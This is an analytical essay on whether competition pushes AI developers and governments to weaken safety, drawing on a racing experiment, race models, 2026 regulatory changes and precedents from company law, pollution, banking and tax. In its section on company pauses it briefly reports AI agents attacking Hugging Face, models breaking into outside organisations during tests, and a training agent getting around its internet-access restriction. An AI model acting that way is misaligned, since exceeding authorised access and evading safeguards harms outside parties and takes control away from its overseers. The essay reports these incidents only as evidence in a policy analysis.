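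At that maximum, two participants who are safe for all nine rounds get 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect about 27 each. But if one participant is always safe, the other can win the whole prize with a single unsafe round and can expect about 103 points.

The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses. Participants acted unsafely about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The maximum risk may have mattered so little because the prize was large. Even at 90%, someone who cuts corners once against a safe rival can expect about 99 points.

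Participants also tended to copy their rivals. In a roughly even race, a participant who had just chosen safe development had 80 to 90% higher odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival's last choice was unsafe. In another analysis that accounted for lasting differences between pairs, the increase was only about a third and fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that happened to contain two reckless players.

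The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with roughly a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. The association was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, a bigger lead was, if anything, associated with slightly more unsafe play.

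Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the points offered for unsafe choices. And volunteers playing for a few minutes have no customers, engineers or regulators to answer to. I would treat the copying as a reasonable guess about how companies behave, but put little weight on the effect of falling behind.

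### What one careful company can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what happens when only one developer slows down. In its model, from November 2026, three developers divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Delay usually lowers the risk of catastrophe because safety research has more time to accumulate, but it postpones profits, and a developer that delays alone is less likely to win the market.

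A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than a certain amount. If a common rule slows all three together, that amount is just the monthly discount rate *r*, here 0.25%. For a developer on its own it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, π is the market prize as a share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. The first term is larger than *r* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With three developers, a π of 0.5 and a κ of 7.5%, the total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure under the common rule.

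The racing developers go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, and the risk is 6%. If only one developer slows to the common pace, its two rivals slow only slightly, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

Under Gan's formulas, the careful developer's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though the world has become safer, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. If all three slowed down together, each would be more than three times as well off as in the race, so they face a collective action problem.

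But these numbers assume that AI companies are racing, so they are not evidence of it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the developers in the model would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how much competition must matter if developers are racing that fast. With an assumed 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule still cuts the chance to about 4%, but competition explains less of the difference.

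All three developers in Gan's model are also in the same country, with no foreign rivals, so one national law would cover them all. The model thus gives a strong reason not to rely on a single company's restraint, but it doesn't show whether foreign competition would undo a national law.

The model also implies that if every developer published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. Gan warns, however, that real releases come late, leave some research private and also help foreign rivals. Publishing the weights of a finished AI model is different, because it shares the product but not necessarily the methods behind it.

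### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety promise with its rivals in mind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable, and it used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. The company dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

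This closely resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. However, Anthropic changed what it promised to do in a future emergency, which isn't the same as testing its current models less. A promise that a company would have broken under pressure may also have been worth little.

Six months later, developers did slow down. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for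 several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The company then said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

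OpenAI held its model back even though Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. This shows that a company can sometimes slow down even when its rivals don't.

The pauses are still consistent with a weaker version of the claim. Most came after a company's own systems had caused trouble, when carrying on could have led to lawsuits, new laws or another embarrassing attack. These threats raised what Han and colleagues call the developer's private risk, and their model predicts that developers become careful when that risk is high enough. The August pauses also lasted only weeks, which is short even compared with the lag of open-weight models.

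The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model. But few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. A much harder test would be a model that customers want and that mainly endangers other people, such as one unusually good at helping to design a pathogen. Competitive pressure would give a company more reason to release that model than one that was merely unreliable.

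Researchers also cannot observe how these companies would have behaved without rivals. If OpenAI had been the only developer at the frontier, it might have paused for six months or for the same two weeks.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gan cites it for the industry's objection that a developer that slows down alone may lose its commercial lead to a rival. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

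Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). So a developer can also copy a rival's caution, as the volunteers in the experiment copied each other's choices. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had itself decided to delay a model over safety concerns.

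Both companies acted unilaterally on outside evaluation, which slows them little, but left the pace of development to a future agreement, as the race models would predict. Outside evaluators may find dangerous faults, but they don't reduce the reward for finishing first. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord later that month, and Gan makes the same criticism of it because it covers controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

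In Gan's model, stricter safety requirements can speed up the race. If every developer has to use 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%, the racing developers raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves less for customers. The risk still falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall further if they didn't speed up.

Critics reply that leading companies have selfish reasons to ask for rules. If a law required tests that cost $200 million a year, a company with annual sales of $20 billion would spend 1% of its revenue on them, while one with sales of $1 billion would spend 20%. A rule that slows everyone equally also keeps the leader in front. OpenAI and Anthropic's reported lobbying against Chinese open-weight models fits this suspicion.

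This is a good reason to distrust the companies' account of their motives, but it doesn't show that the race is imaginary. In Gan's model, a purely selfish developer would welcome a common rule because all developers are better off under it. A company could easily give the same speech whether it was trapped in a real race or trying to protect its profits.

An agreement among the companies themselves can also look like a cartel, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back new products. Gan suggests that competition authorities should treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

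The specific rules a company asks for reveal more than its general support for regulation. A speed limit on every frontier developer would hurt the leaders somewhat, at least in the short run, whereas a ban on Chinese models would remove some of their cheapest competitors and leave OpenAI and Anthropic free to develop AI as fast as before.

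## Do governments weaken AI rules to attract or keep developers?

A single national law could slow every developer in Gan's model, but a government may refuse to pass such a law, or repeal it, if it expects to lose the industry to a country with laxer rules. *AI Regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) warns of this kind of race among governments and predicts mostly fragmented national rules.

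### A game between two states

Suppose two states each have an AI industry worth 5 (all numbers here are invented), and each chooses strict or lax rules. A lax state causes harm of 4 to itself and 4 to its neighbour, for example because its developers release models that help criminals everywhere. If only one state is lax, a share *m* of the strict state's industry moves there.

| A state's choice | Its payoff if half can move (*m* = 0.5) | Its payoff if all can move (*m* = 1) |
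|---|---|---|
| Strict, rival strict | 5 | 5 |
| Lax, rival strict | 3.5 | 6 |
| Strict, rival lax | −1.5 | −4 |
| Lax, rival lax | −3 | −3 |

A state that relaxes its rules gains 5*m* of industry and suffers 4 of extra harm at home, so relaxing them benefits the state only when 5*m* > 4, or *m* > 0.8. The same condition applies if the rival's rules are already lax, because the state then keeps 5*m* of industry that it would otherwise lose.

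If the whole industry can move, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better with lax rules whatever its rival does (6 instead of 5 if the rival is strict, −3 instead of −4 if the rival is lax), but both end up with −3 when they could have had 5 by staying strict. If only half the industry can move, each state does better with strict rules whatever its rival does, so they don't need a treaty.

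A selfish government ignores the harm it causes abroad. If the same total harm of 8 fell 1 at home and 7 abroad, lax rules would leave such a government better off whenever *m* exceeded 0.2. If all 8 fell at home, lax rules would never leave it better off, because a state can gain at most 5 from them. The incentive to weaken rules therefore depends heavily on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that accidents mostly hurt people where a system is used.

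The type of rule also affects *m*. A developer can't escape a market rule by moving, so *m* should be close to zero unless foreign rivals take its business in other countries.

States with different amounts of industry have different incentives to relax their rules. Suppose one state hosts 9 of the 10 units of industry, the other hosts 1, and the share that moves to a laxer state, *m*, is 0.6. The small state can attract 5.4 units by relaxing its rules, which outweighs the harm of 4 it would suffer as a result. The large state would gain at most 0.6 by relaxing its rules first, but once the small state has done so, it would rather accept 4 of extra harm than lose 5.4 units of industry. A country with few developers could therefore start a race that the main host would not have started.

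Governments can also respond to each other over time. Suppose each state stays strict as long as the other does, and otherwise goes lax for good. At full mobility, a state that undercuts its rival gets 6 for one year and −3 in every later year, instead of 5 every year. If it values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, it stays strict when

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 − 3δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/9.

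Even a very short-sighted government would meet that condition. But the calculation assumes that the rival notices at once and wins back the developers it lost by loosening its own rules. Developers might instead stay where they are, which would make it much more attractive to loosen rules without warning.

Governments also have to guess *m*. If the true value is 0.3 and a government believes it is 0.9, it will choose lax rules expecting a payoff of 5.5 and get 2.5. Developers know more than officials about how easily they could move, and they have a reason to exaggerate it. In 2025 Anthropic told the White House that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The warning was about a shortage of electricity, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a safety law.

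### Rules that governments have loosened

The United States has been the most open about loosening rules to beat a rival. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. He called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, and asked for a plan to secure the country's "global AI dominance".

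Federal attempts to override state AI laws have achieved less. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists two later attempts, a White House framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July. The order, the framework and the proposed statement are not statutes, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law.

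Congress could weaken AI rules by overriding state laws. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House published a draft bill that would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

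The bill has changed since the elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both chambers. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which the bill would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

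The original bill set a ceiling in those three areas, which would have stopped states from adopting stricter rules than Congress's. Trahan's version instead sets a floor, which stops them from adopting laxer ones. In the two-state game, a floor removes the option of undercutting, as a treaty would have to do between countries. A ceiling still allows undercutting, but it spares companies from following fifty sets of rules.

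The European Union has postponed rules without repealing them. Its AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date after months of negotiation, according to a July commentary in Observer. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

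Britain has no general AI law to weaken. Observers have expected a bill since the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, but the government has left the oversight of AI to existing regulators of finance, data and telecoms.

China loosened its 2023 rules on generative AI before they took effect. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that developers could hardly have met. They kept the security assessments, algorithm registration and controls on political content.

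### Rules that governments have tightened

American states have kept passing AI laws despite federal pressure. California's SB 53 applies to the developers with the most to lose from regulation, and those developers have remained in the state. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

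The technology trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports CCIA's own count of 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 introduced. The count does not show how many of the enacted bills burden a frontier developer.

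More state laws may follow. On 22 November, governors of both parties asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports earlier this year and will reintroduce it next session.

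The industry's campaign for a national ceiling is evidence against a race among the states. If states were afraid to regulate because developers might leave, companies wouldn't need Congress to stop them. CCIA's president warns that some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult, but he is talking about customers losing a product, not developers moving out of the state.

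The Trump administration has also tightened controls when it saw a danger to national security, even though doing so did not help American companies sell abroad. Besides the June order on Anthropic's models, it had OpenAI limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at first only in the United States, according to news.at's *Tauziehen um Anwendungsrechte für neue KI aus den USA*.

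Europe's record is also mixed. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Italy went further than the EU. Its decree, in force since 30 September, adds criminal penalties for companies that fail to apply required safeguards or human oversight to high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

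Britain has moved towards regulation since October. On 12 October its AI minister said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). A week later the government added a clause on AI to a cybersecurity bill and said that detailed rules and a consultation would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

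Commentators disagree about how much the clause does. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refuse. Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, describes in *Cyber security* a much smaller power to gather information after somebody loses control of an agent. He adds that when an MP asked the minister for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

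In November a House of Commons committee asked for a full AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator that could pause dangerous training. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* notes that the AI Security Institute still relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). His main proposal, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year.

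China's newest rules are also stricter than its earlier ones. Rules on services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable some of their customisable agents, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The export controls China proposed in October would further limit its leading developers.

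Governments have continued to adopt AI rules that their rivals lack, which is evidence against a general race to the bottom. But counting adopted rules doesn't capture how competition weakened some laws before they passed. California enacted SB 53 but not the stronger SB 1047, and nobody can say how strict SB 53 would have been if legislators had never worried about losing developers.

Most of these new rules also deal with harms that voters can see at home, such as fake intimate images, unsafe products for children and attacks on public services. The game predicts this, because a government has less to gain from lax rules when the harm falls on its own country. By the same reasoning, there is less reason to expect strict rules on dangers that fall mainly on foreigners.

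### How to tell whether competition was the cause

Officials who loosen a rule often say they did it for competitiveness, but that statement alone is weak evidence of their reason. At least three other things could explain the change: companies lobby for rules that are cheaper to comply with whether or not they have foreign rivals, the rule's burdens may outweigh its benefits, and the government may not be ready to enforce it.

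The case that competition led a government to weaken a rule is stronger if developers could have escaped the rule by leaving, or were losing business to rivals who didn't have to follow it. It is stronger still if officials discussed those rivals before deciding, and if the other explanations would not have been enough by themselves to cause the change.

**The EU delay.** The European Commission cared about competition. In an April 2025 plan, it said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI and stressed the need to be more competitive. Large companies had also asked for a pause.

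But the high-risk duties depend on where a product is sold. A company that sells hiring software in France has the same duties whether it writes the software in Paris or in Texas, so moving to Texas would not reduce them. The delay also helps its American competitors just as much. It left in place the separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the firms that a government would most want to attract.

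Unreadiness explains more of the delay than competition for developers does. When the Commission proposed the delay, it tied the new dates to the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and those standards were late. The EU also gave member states another year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes. Sandboxes help developers, so postponing them is unlikely to attract developers, but a need for more time would explain both delays.

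Late standards would probably have forced some delay even if Europe had no rivals. Worries about competition may have made politicians more willing to accept a long delay. If the standards are finished and the EU still postpones the duties again in 2027, competition will be a much better explanation than it is for the current delay.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI Act meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about things like jobs and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

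Colorado did weaken its Act, but this doesn't look like competition between states. The Act covered companies that did business in Colorado, so a developer could not escape it by moving to Texas, and xAI went to court instead. The lawsuits and the threat of losing federal money are enough to explain why legislators acted when they did, although lobbying over the cost of compliance may also have mattered.

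Foreign competition may still have affected Colorado indirectly, through the federal government. The administration justifies its campaign against state laws partly by the need to beat China. If it means this, Colorado weakened its law because the federal government feared losing to China, even though no company threatened to leave the state.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order fits the competition explanation better, since he gave China as a reason from the beginning. But it also had an obvious domestic cause. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that the AI industry donated heavily to elect him on the promise that he would leave the technology alone. Fear of China or a debt to his donors would each have been reason enough to revoke the order, so we can't infer from the revocation which one moved him.

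Governments can also weaken AI rules under pressure from a stronger ally. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the United States pushing its allies to deregulate. A country that drops an AI law to avoid a trade dispute with the United States isn't trying to attract developers, and a treaty on AI standards would not remove the US pressure.

A country without leading developers may worry more about getting access to models. Smith argues that British regulation could slow the arrival of American models that the country needs to defend itself against hackers. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. However, Britain had no AI law at the time, so developers must have had other reasons, perhaps data protection law or commercial priorities. The figures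 therefore can't show how much a British AI law would add to the delays.

### Austria's offer of legal stability

Governments can compete for developers by offering better rules instead of weaker ones. In June 2026, after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU bring the company to Europe. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital" and values that suited the company, according to Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions*. Frings (2026), in *Pröll forciert Ansiedelung eines KI-Giganten in EU*, reports that he wanted Anthropic to move its headquarters from California. Pröll wrote that Europe would set Anthropic free rather than constrain it.

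The offer made some sense because the US Commerce Department had withdrawn access to the models within days of their release and restored it about three weeks later, without any new law. Executives at leading AI companies told Politico that this improvised oversight was worse than anything Biden had proposed. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American standards body that would review models before release, modelled on the industry-funded body that oversees Wall Street. *Observer* concludes that companies care about how predictable rules are, separately from how strict they are, because a founder can plan around a demanding law but not around an official's unpredictable decisions. It offers no data on where companies have gone.

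If that is right, a government could attract developers with stricter rules than its rivals'. In the game, looser rules would no longer bring in industry, and *m* could even be negative.

But Austria's offer was weak. Pröll didn't explain how Anthropic could move and admitted that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic didn't immediately respond, and the German article *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026) rated the chances as slim. The company could already sell in Europe, so market access was not a new benefit. Pröll also promised legal certainty when the EU was about to change the start date of its main AI law, only weeks before companies had to comply.

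Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, raises a more basic problem, which is that a developer in Vienna would still need American chips and, most likely, American cloud services. By Toma's figures, the US has about three-quarters of frontier AI computing power, and large American providers hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market. The US government could cut off the chips or the cloud services. It could also treat the developer's move as an export of technology, much as Beijing treated the sale of Manus. Even if Austria promised stable Austrian and European rules, the developer would still be exposed to changes in American ones.

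### Does deregulation defeat its own purpose?

If governments do deregulate to get ahead, they may be making a mistake. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight now to win a lasting lead in AI. He accepts that the lead would be valuable but argues that deregulation won't produce it.

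He makes three arguments against deregulation. First, any lead it gives a country won't last, because AI capabilities spread too quickly. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Second, deregulation does little for innovation, since clear rules reassure investors by reducing uncertainty about liability. Third, it makes the country less safe. Without rules, foreign propagandists and hackers get better tools, then more groups become able to make biological weapons, and eventually rival states rush to deploy systems that none of them can control. If every country deregulates, they all become more vulnerable.

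Abiri's opponents can fairly reply to the first part that even a short lead can matter a great deal. Kimi K3 was only months behind the leading models but far worse at attacking web browsers, and defenders can use such a gap to fix flaws. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow instead of disappearing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that if the United States stopped developing AI, it would hand the technology's power to adversaries who don't share American values.

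Some rules burden developers more than others. Publishing a safety plan takes a large company very little time, while a long wait for approval, like Baidu's, delays it far more. A government could reasonably keep a publication requirement and still worry about long approval waits.

Even if every country loses from a race, one government may not gain by leaving it, and this is the hardest objection to Abiri's claim that "the only way to win this game is not to play". In the two-state game at full mobility, a state that refuses to play while its rival is lax gets −4, which is worse than the −3 it would get by joining in.

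He can answer that the game is the wrong model. If leads are brief, good rules cost little, and most of the harm from lax rules falls at home, then *m* is small, the harm at home is large, and strict rules are best whatever the rival does. In that case, governments have misjudged their own interests rather than being trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, and each could correct the mistake with an ordinary national law. His argument is therefore a better reason for the United States to regulate its own developers than to wait for China to sign a treaty.

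## What happened when firms in other industries could choose their regulator?

AI rules are too new to show how competition over them will end. Companies in several older industries have been able to choose their regulator for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Firms often moved towards weaker rules, but governments weakened their own rules in response much less often.

### Company law in the United States

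An American company can easily change which state's company law governs it, as Tesla did when it moved its legal seat to Texas. By January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had registered in Delaware, which had well under 1% of the country's population.

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote in 1974 of a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead", as quoted in *The Race to the Middle* (2025). Delaware earns fees from the companies it registers, and managers largely decide where to register. Cary concluded that Delaware wrote lax rules to please managers, which harmed shareholders, and he asked Congress to set national standards.

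Roberta Romano of Yale Law School, who surveys the debate in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014), gave the best-known reply. She argues that a company's shares lose value when its manager picks a bad law. The company then finds it harder to raise money, and a buyer may take it over and replace the manager. States therefore have a reason to write laws that shareholders like.

The two theories predict opposite effects on share prices. In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), Guhan Subramanian compared the market value of companies registered in Delaware with that of similar companies registered elsewhere. Small Delaware companies were worth 2 to 3% more between 1991 and 1996, but not afterwards, and larger ones were worth no more in any year from 1991 to 2002. These results are hard to reconcile with Cary's claim that Delaware law harms shareholders, but they also give Romano's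 theory little support. Share prices also don't measure harm to employees, customers or others.

The states never agreed on common standards. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which applies to companies that list their shares in the United States, whatever state or country they are registered in. Competition between states still affects state law, though. In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a controlling shareholder, after Tesla had moved its registration out of the state and other companies were leaving or considering it.

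### Polluting factories

For years, economists found little evidence that a country's pollution rules drove manufacturers to build their next factories abroad, or that manufacturers who stayed lost sales to foreign factories not subject to the rules. Grossman and Krueger, for example, studied whether American industries' pollution costs affected trade with Mexico, and later researchers count their study among those that found no robust effect.

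*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) explains how earlier studies could have missed the tendency of stricter pollution rules to increase imports. Suppose a sector contains two industries of equal size, a clean one that spends 1% of its value added on pollution control and a dirty one that spends 9%, for an average of 5%. A stricter rule raises the clean industry's cost to 1.5% and drives the dirty one abroad. Imports rise, but the sector's average cost falls from 5% to 1.5% because only the clean industry is left. A researcher who compares costs with imports might conclude that stricter rules reduce imports.

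To reduce such errors, Levinson and Taylor compared each of about 130 American manufacturing sectors with itself over time, using data on trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. A 1% rise in a sector's pollution costs was associated with a 0.2% rise in net imports from Mexico and a 0.4% rise from Canada. They then estimated the costs indirectly, from incomes in the states where each sector was located and pollution from other industries there. The effects grew to 0.4% for Mexico and 0.6% for Canada. For the average sector, pollution costs raised net imports by an amount equal to about 10% of the growth in trade.

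The indirect method is open to doubt because it fails a standard statistical check on whether those state characteristics affect trade in other ways. But the simpler method also shows an effect. By its estimate, in the 20 sectors whose pollution costs rose most, those costs increased net imports from Canada by an amount equal to about half the growth in trade. Levinson and Taylor warn, however, that an average effect may not apply to such extreme cases.

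*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) examined which industries respond most to pollution costs. It used data on 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992, with transport costs, spending on buildings and clustering in one region as measures of how hard each industry was to move. In industries that were easy to move by all three measures, a 10% rise in pollution costs was associated with a rise of about 3% in net imports. In industries that were hard to move, the increase was about 0.4%. Cement works and paper mills pollute heavily but are hard to move, because both are expensive to build and cement is also expensive to ship.

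Ederington and colleagues also found no evidence that trade responds more to pollution rules in industries where the rules cost more. It should respond more there if, as is commonly argued, the rules hardly affect trade because they cost so little, about 1% of spending on materials on average. The industries with the highest pollution costs tend to be the hardest to move.

Higher imports don't prove that factories moved. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies that find stricter American environmental rules raise net imports, but notes that none examines where foreign production or pollution increased.

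The US government didn't relax its pollution rules in response to the loss of trade. The cost of controlling pollution roughly doubled as a share of value added during the years that Levinson and Taylor studied. The US, Canada and Mexico never adopted common limits for factories, and their 1994 side agreement on the environment mainly committed each of them to enforce its own laws. Governments did coordinate on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which harm people everywhere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out would have had few places to sell them. Every member of the United Nations joined, and production has almost ended.

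### Banks

A bank can lend abroad or open a foreign branch much faster than a manufacturer can build a factory. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), Houston, Lin and Ma studied the loans and other assets that banks from 26 countries held in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They combined these figures with surveys of each country's banking rules and allowed for differences in income, distance, language and other influences.

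Banks put more money into countries with lighter rules. Other things being equal, their holdings grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest limits on what banks may do than in the country with the most. This is a large difference, since average growth was 2.9% a year. Banks from strict countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in lax ones.

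But lax rules had a much greater effect in countries with advanced economies and strong protection of property and lenders' rights. Banks wanted courts that would help them get their money back, as well as light supervision. A typical improvement in lenders' rights raised the growth of inflows by about 6%, roughly five times the effect of a comparable drop in financial transparency.

The direction of cause is hard to establish, since a government might change its rules in response to money arriving or leaving. Houston and colleagues tried several ways to deal with this and got similar results. They also found that most countries tightened their limits on banks' activities between 1999 and 2006, even as money flowed towards places with fewer limits. Most governments therefore didn't join a race to the bottom, despite this regulatory arbitrage by banks.

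Not all such arbitrage is clearly harmful. Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, describes research with Andrew Karolyi on banks that buy foreign banks. The buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than the countries where they bought, and share prices reacted better to those acquisitions. A bank from a stricter country may bring better management to a laxer one. But shareholders' gains don't show that depositors or taxpayers are safer.

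Governments began to coordinate before the period this data covers. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed that international banks should have capital (mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries came to apply this standard, though it has no legal force. The agreement still left room for the differences that Houston and colleagues measured. Banks also got around it at home by moving risky assets off their balance sheets and into separate entities, which helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

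The committee then wrote stricter standards, which depend on the largest members applying them. The agreement has no penalty for delay, so it can give members another reason to wait for their rivals. In 2025 Britain postponed its latest Basel rules to 2027 while it waited for clarity about American plans, and the EU postponed its rules on trading risks for much the same reason.

### Corporate tax

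A multinational company can move its taxable profit without moving any staff or machines. For example, it can transfer a patent to a subsidiary in Bermuda and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimated how much profit companies shift this way by comparing the profitability of foreign-owned and local firms in the same country. In some low-tax countries, the foreign-owned firms were about ten times as profitable as the local ones.

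Suppose local firms in a tax haven report 40 cents of profit for every dollar they pay in wages, and foreign-owned firms report $4. If the foreign-owned firms pay $1 billion in wages, they report $4 billion in profit, while local firms with the same wage bill would report $400 million. The method treats roughly the extra $3.6 billion as profit the companies earned elsewhere. Across all havens, it implies that multinationals shift 36% of the profits they make abroad. American companies shift twice as much as others.

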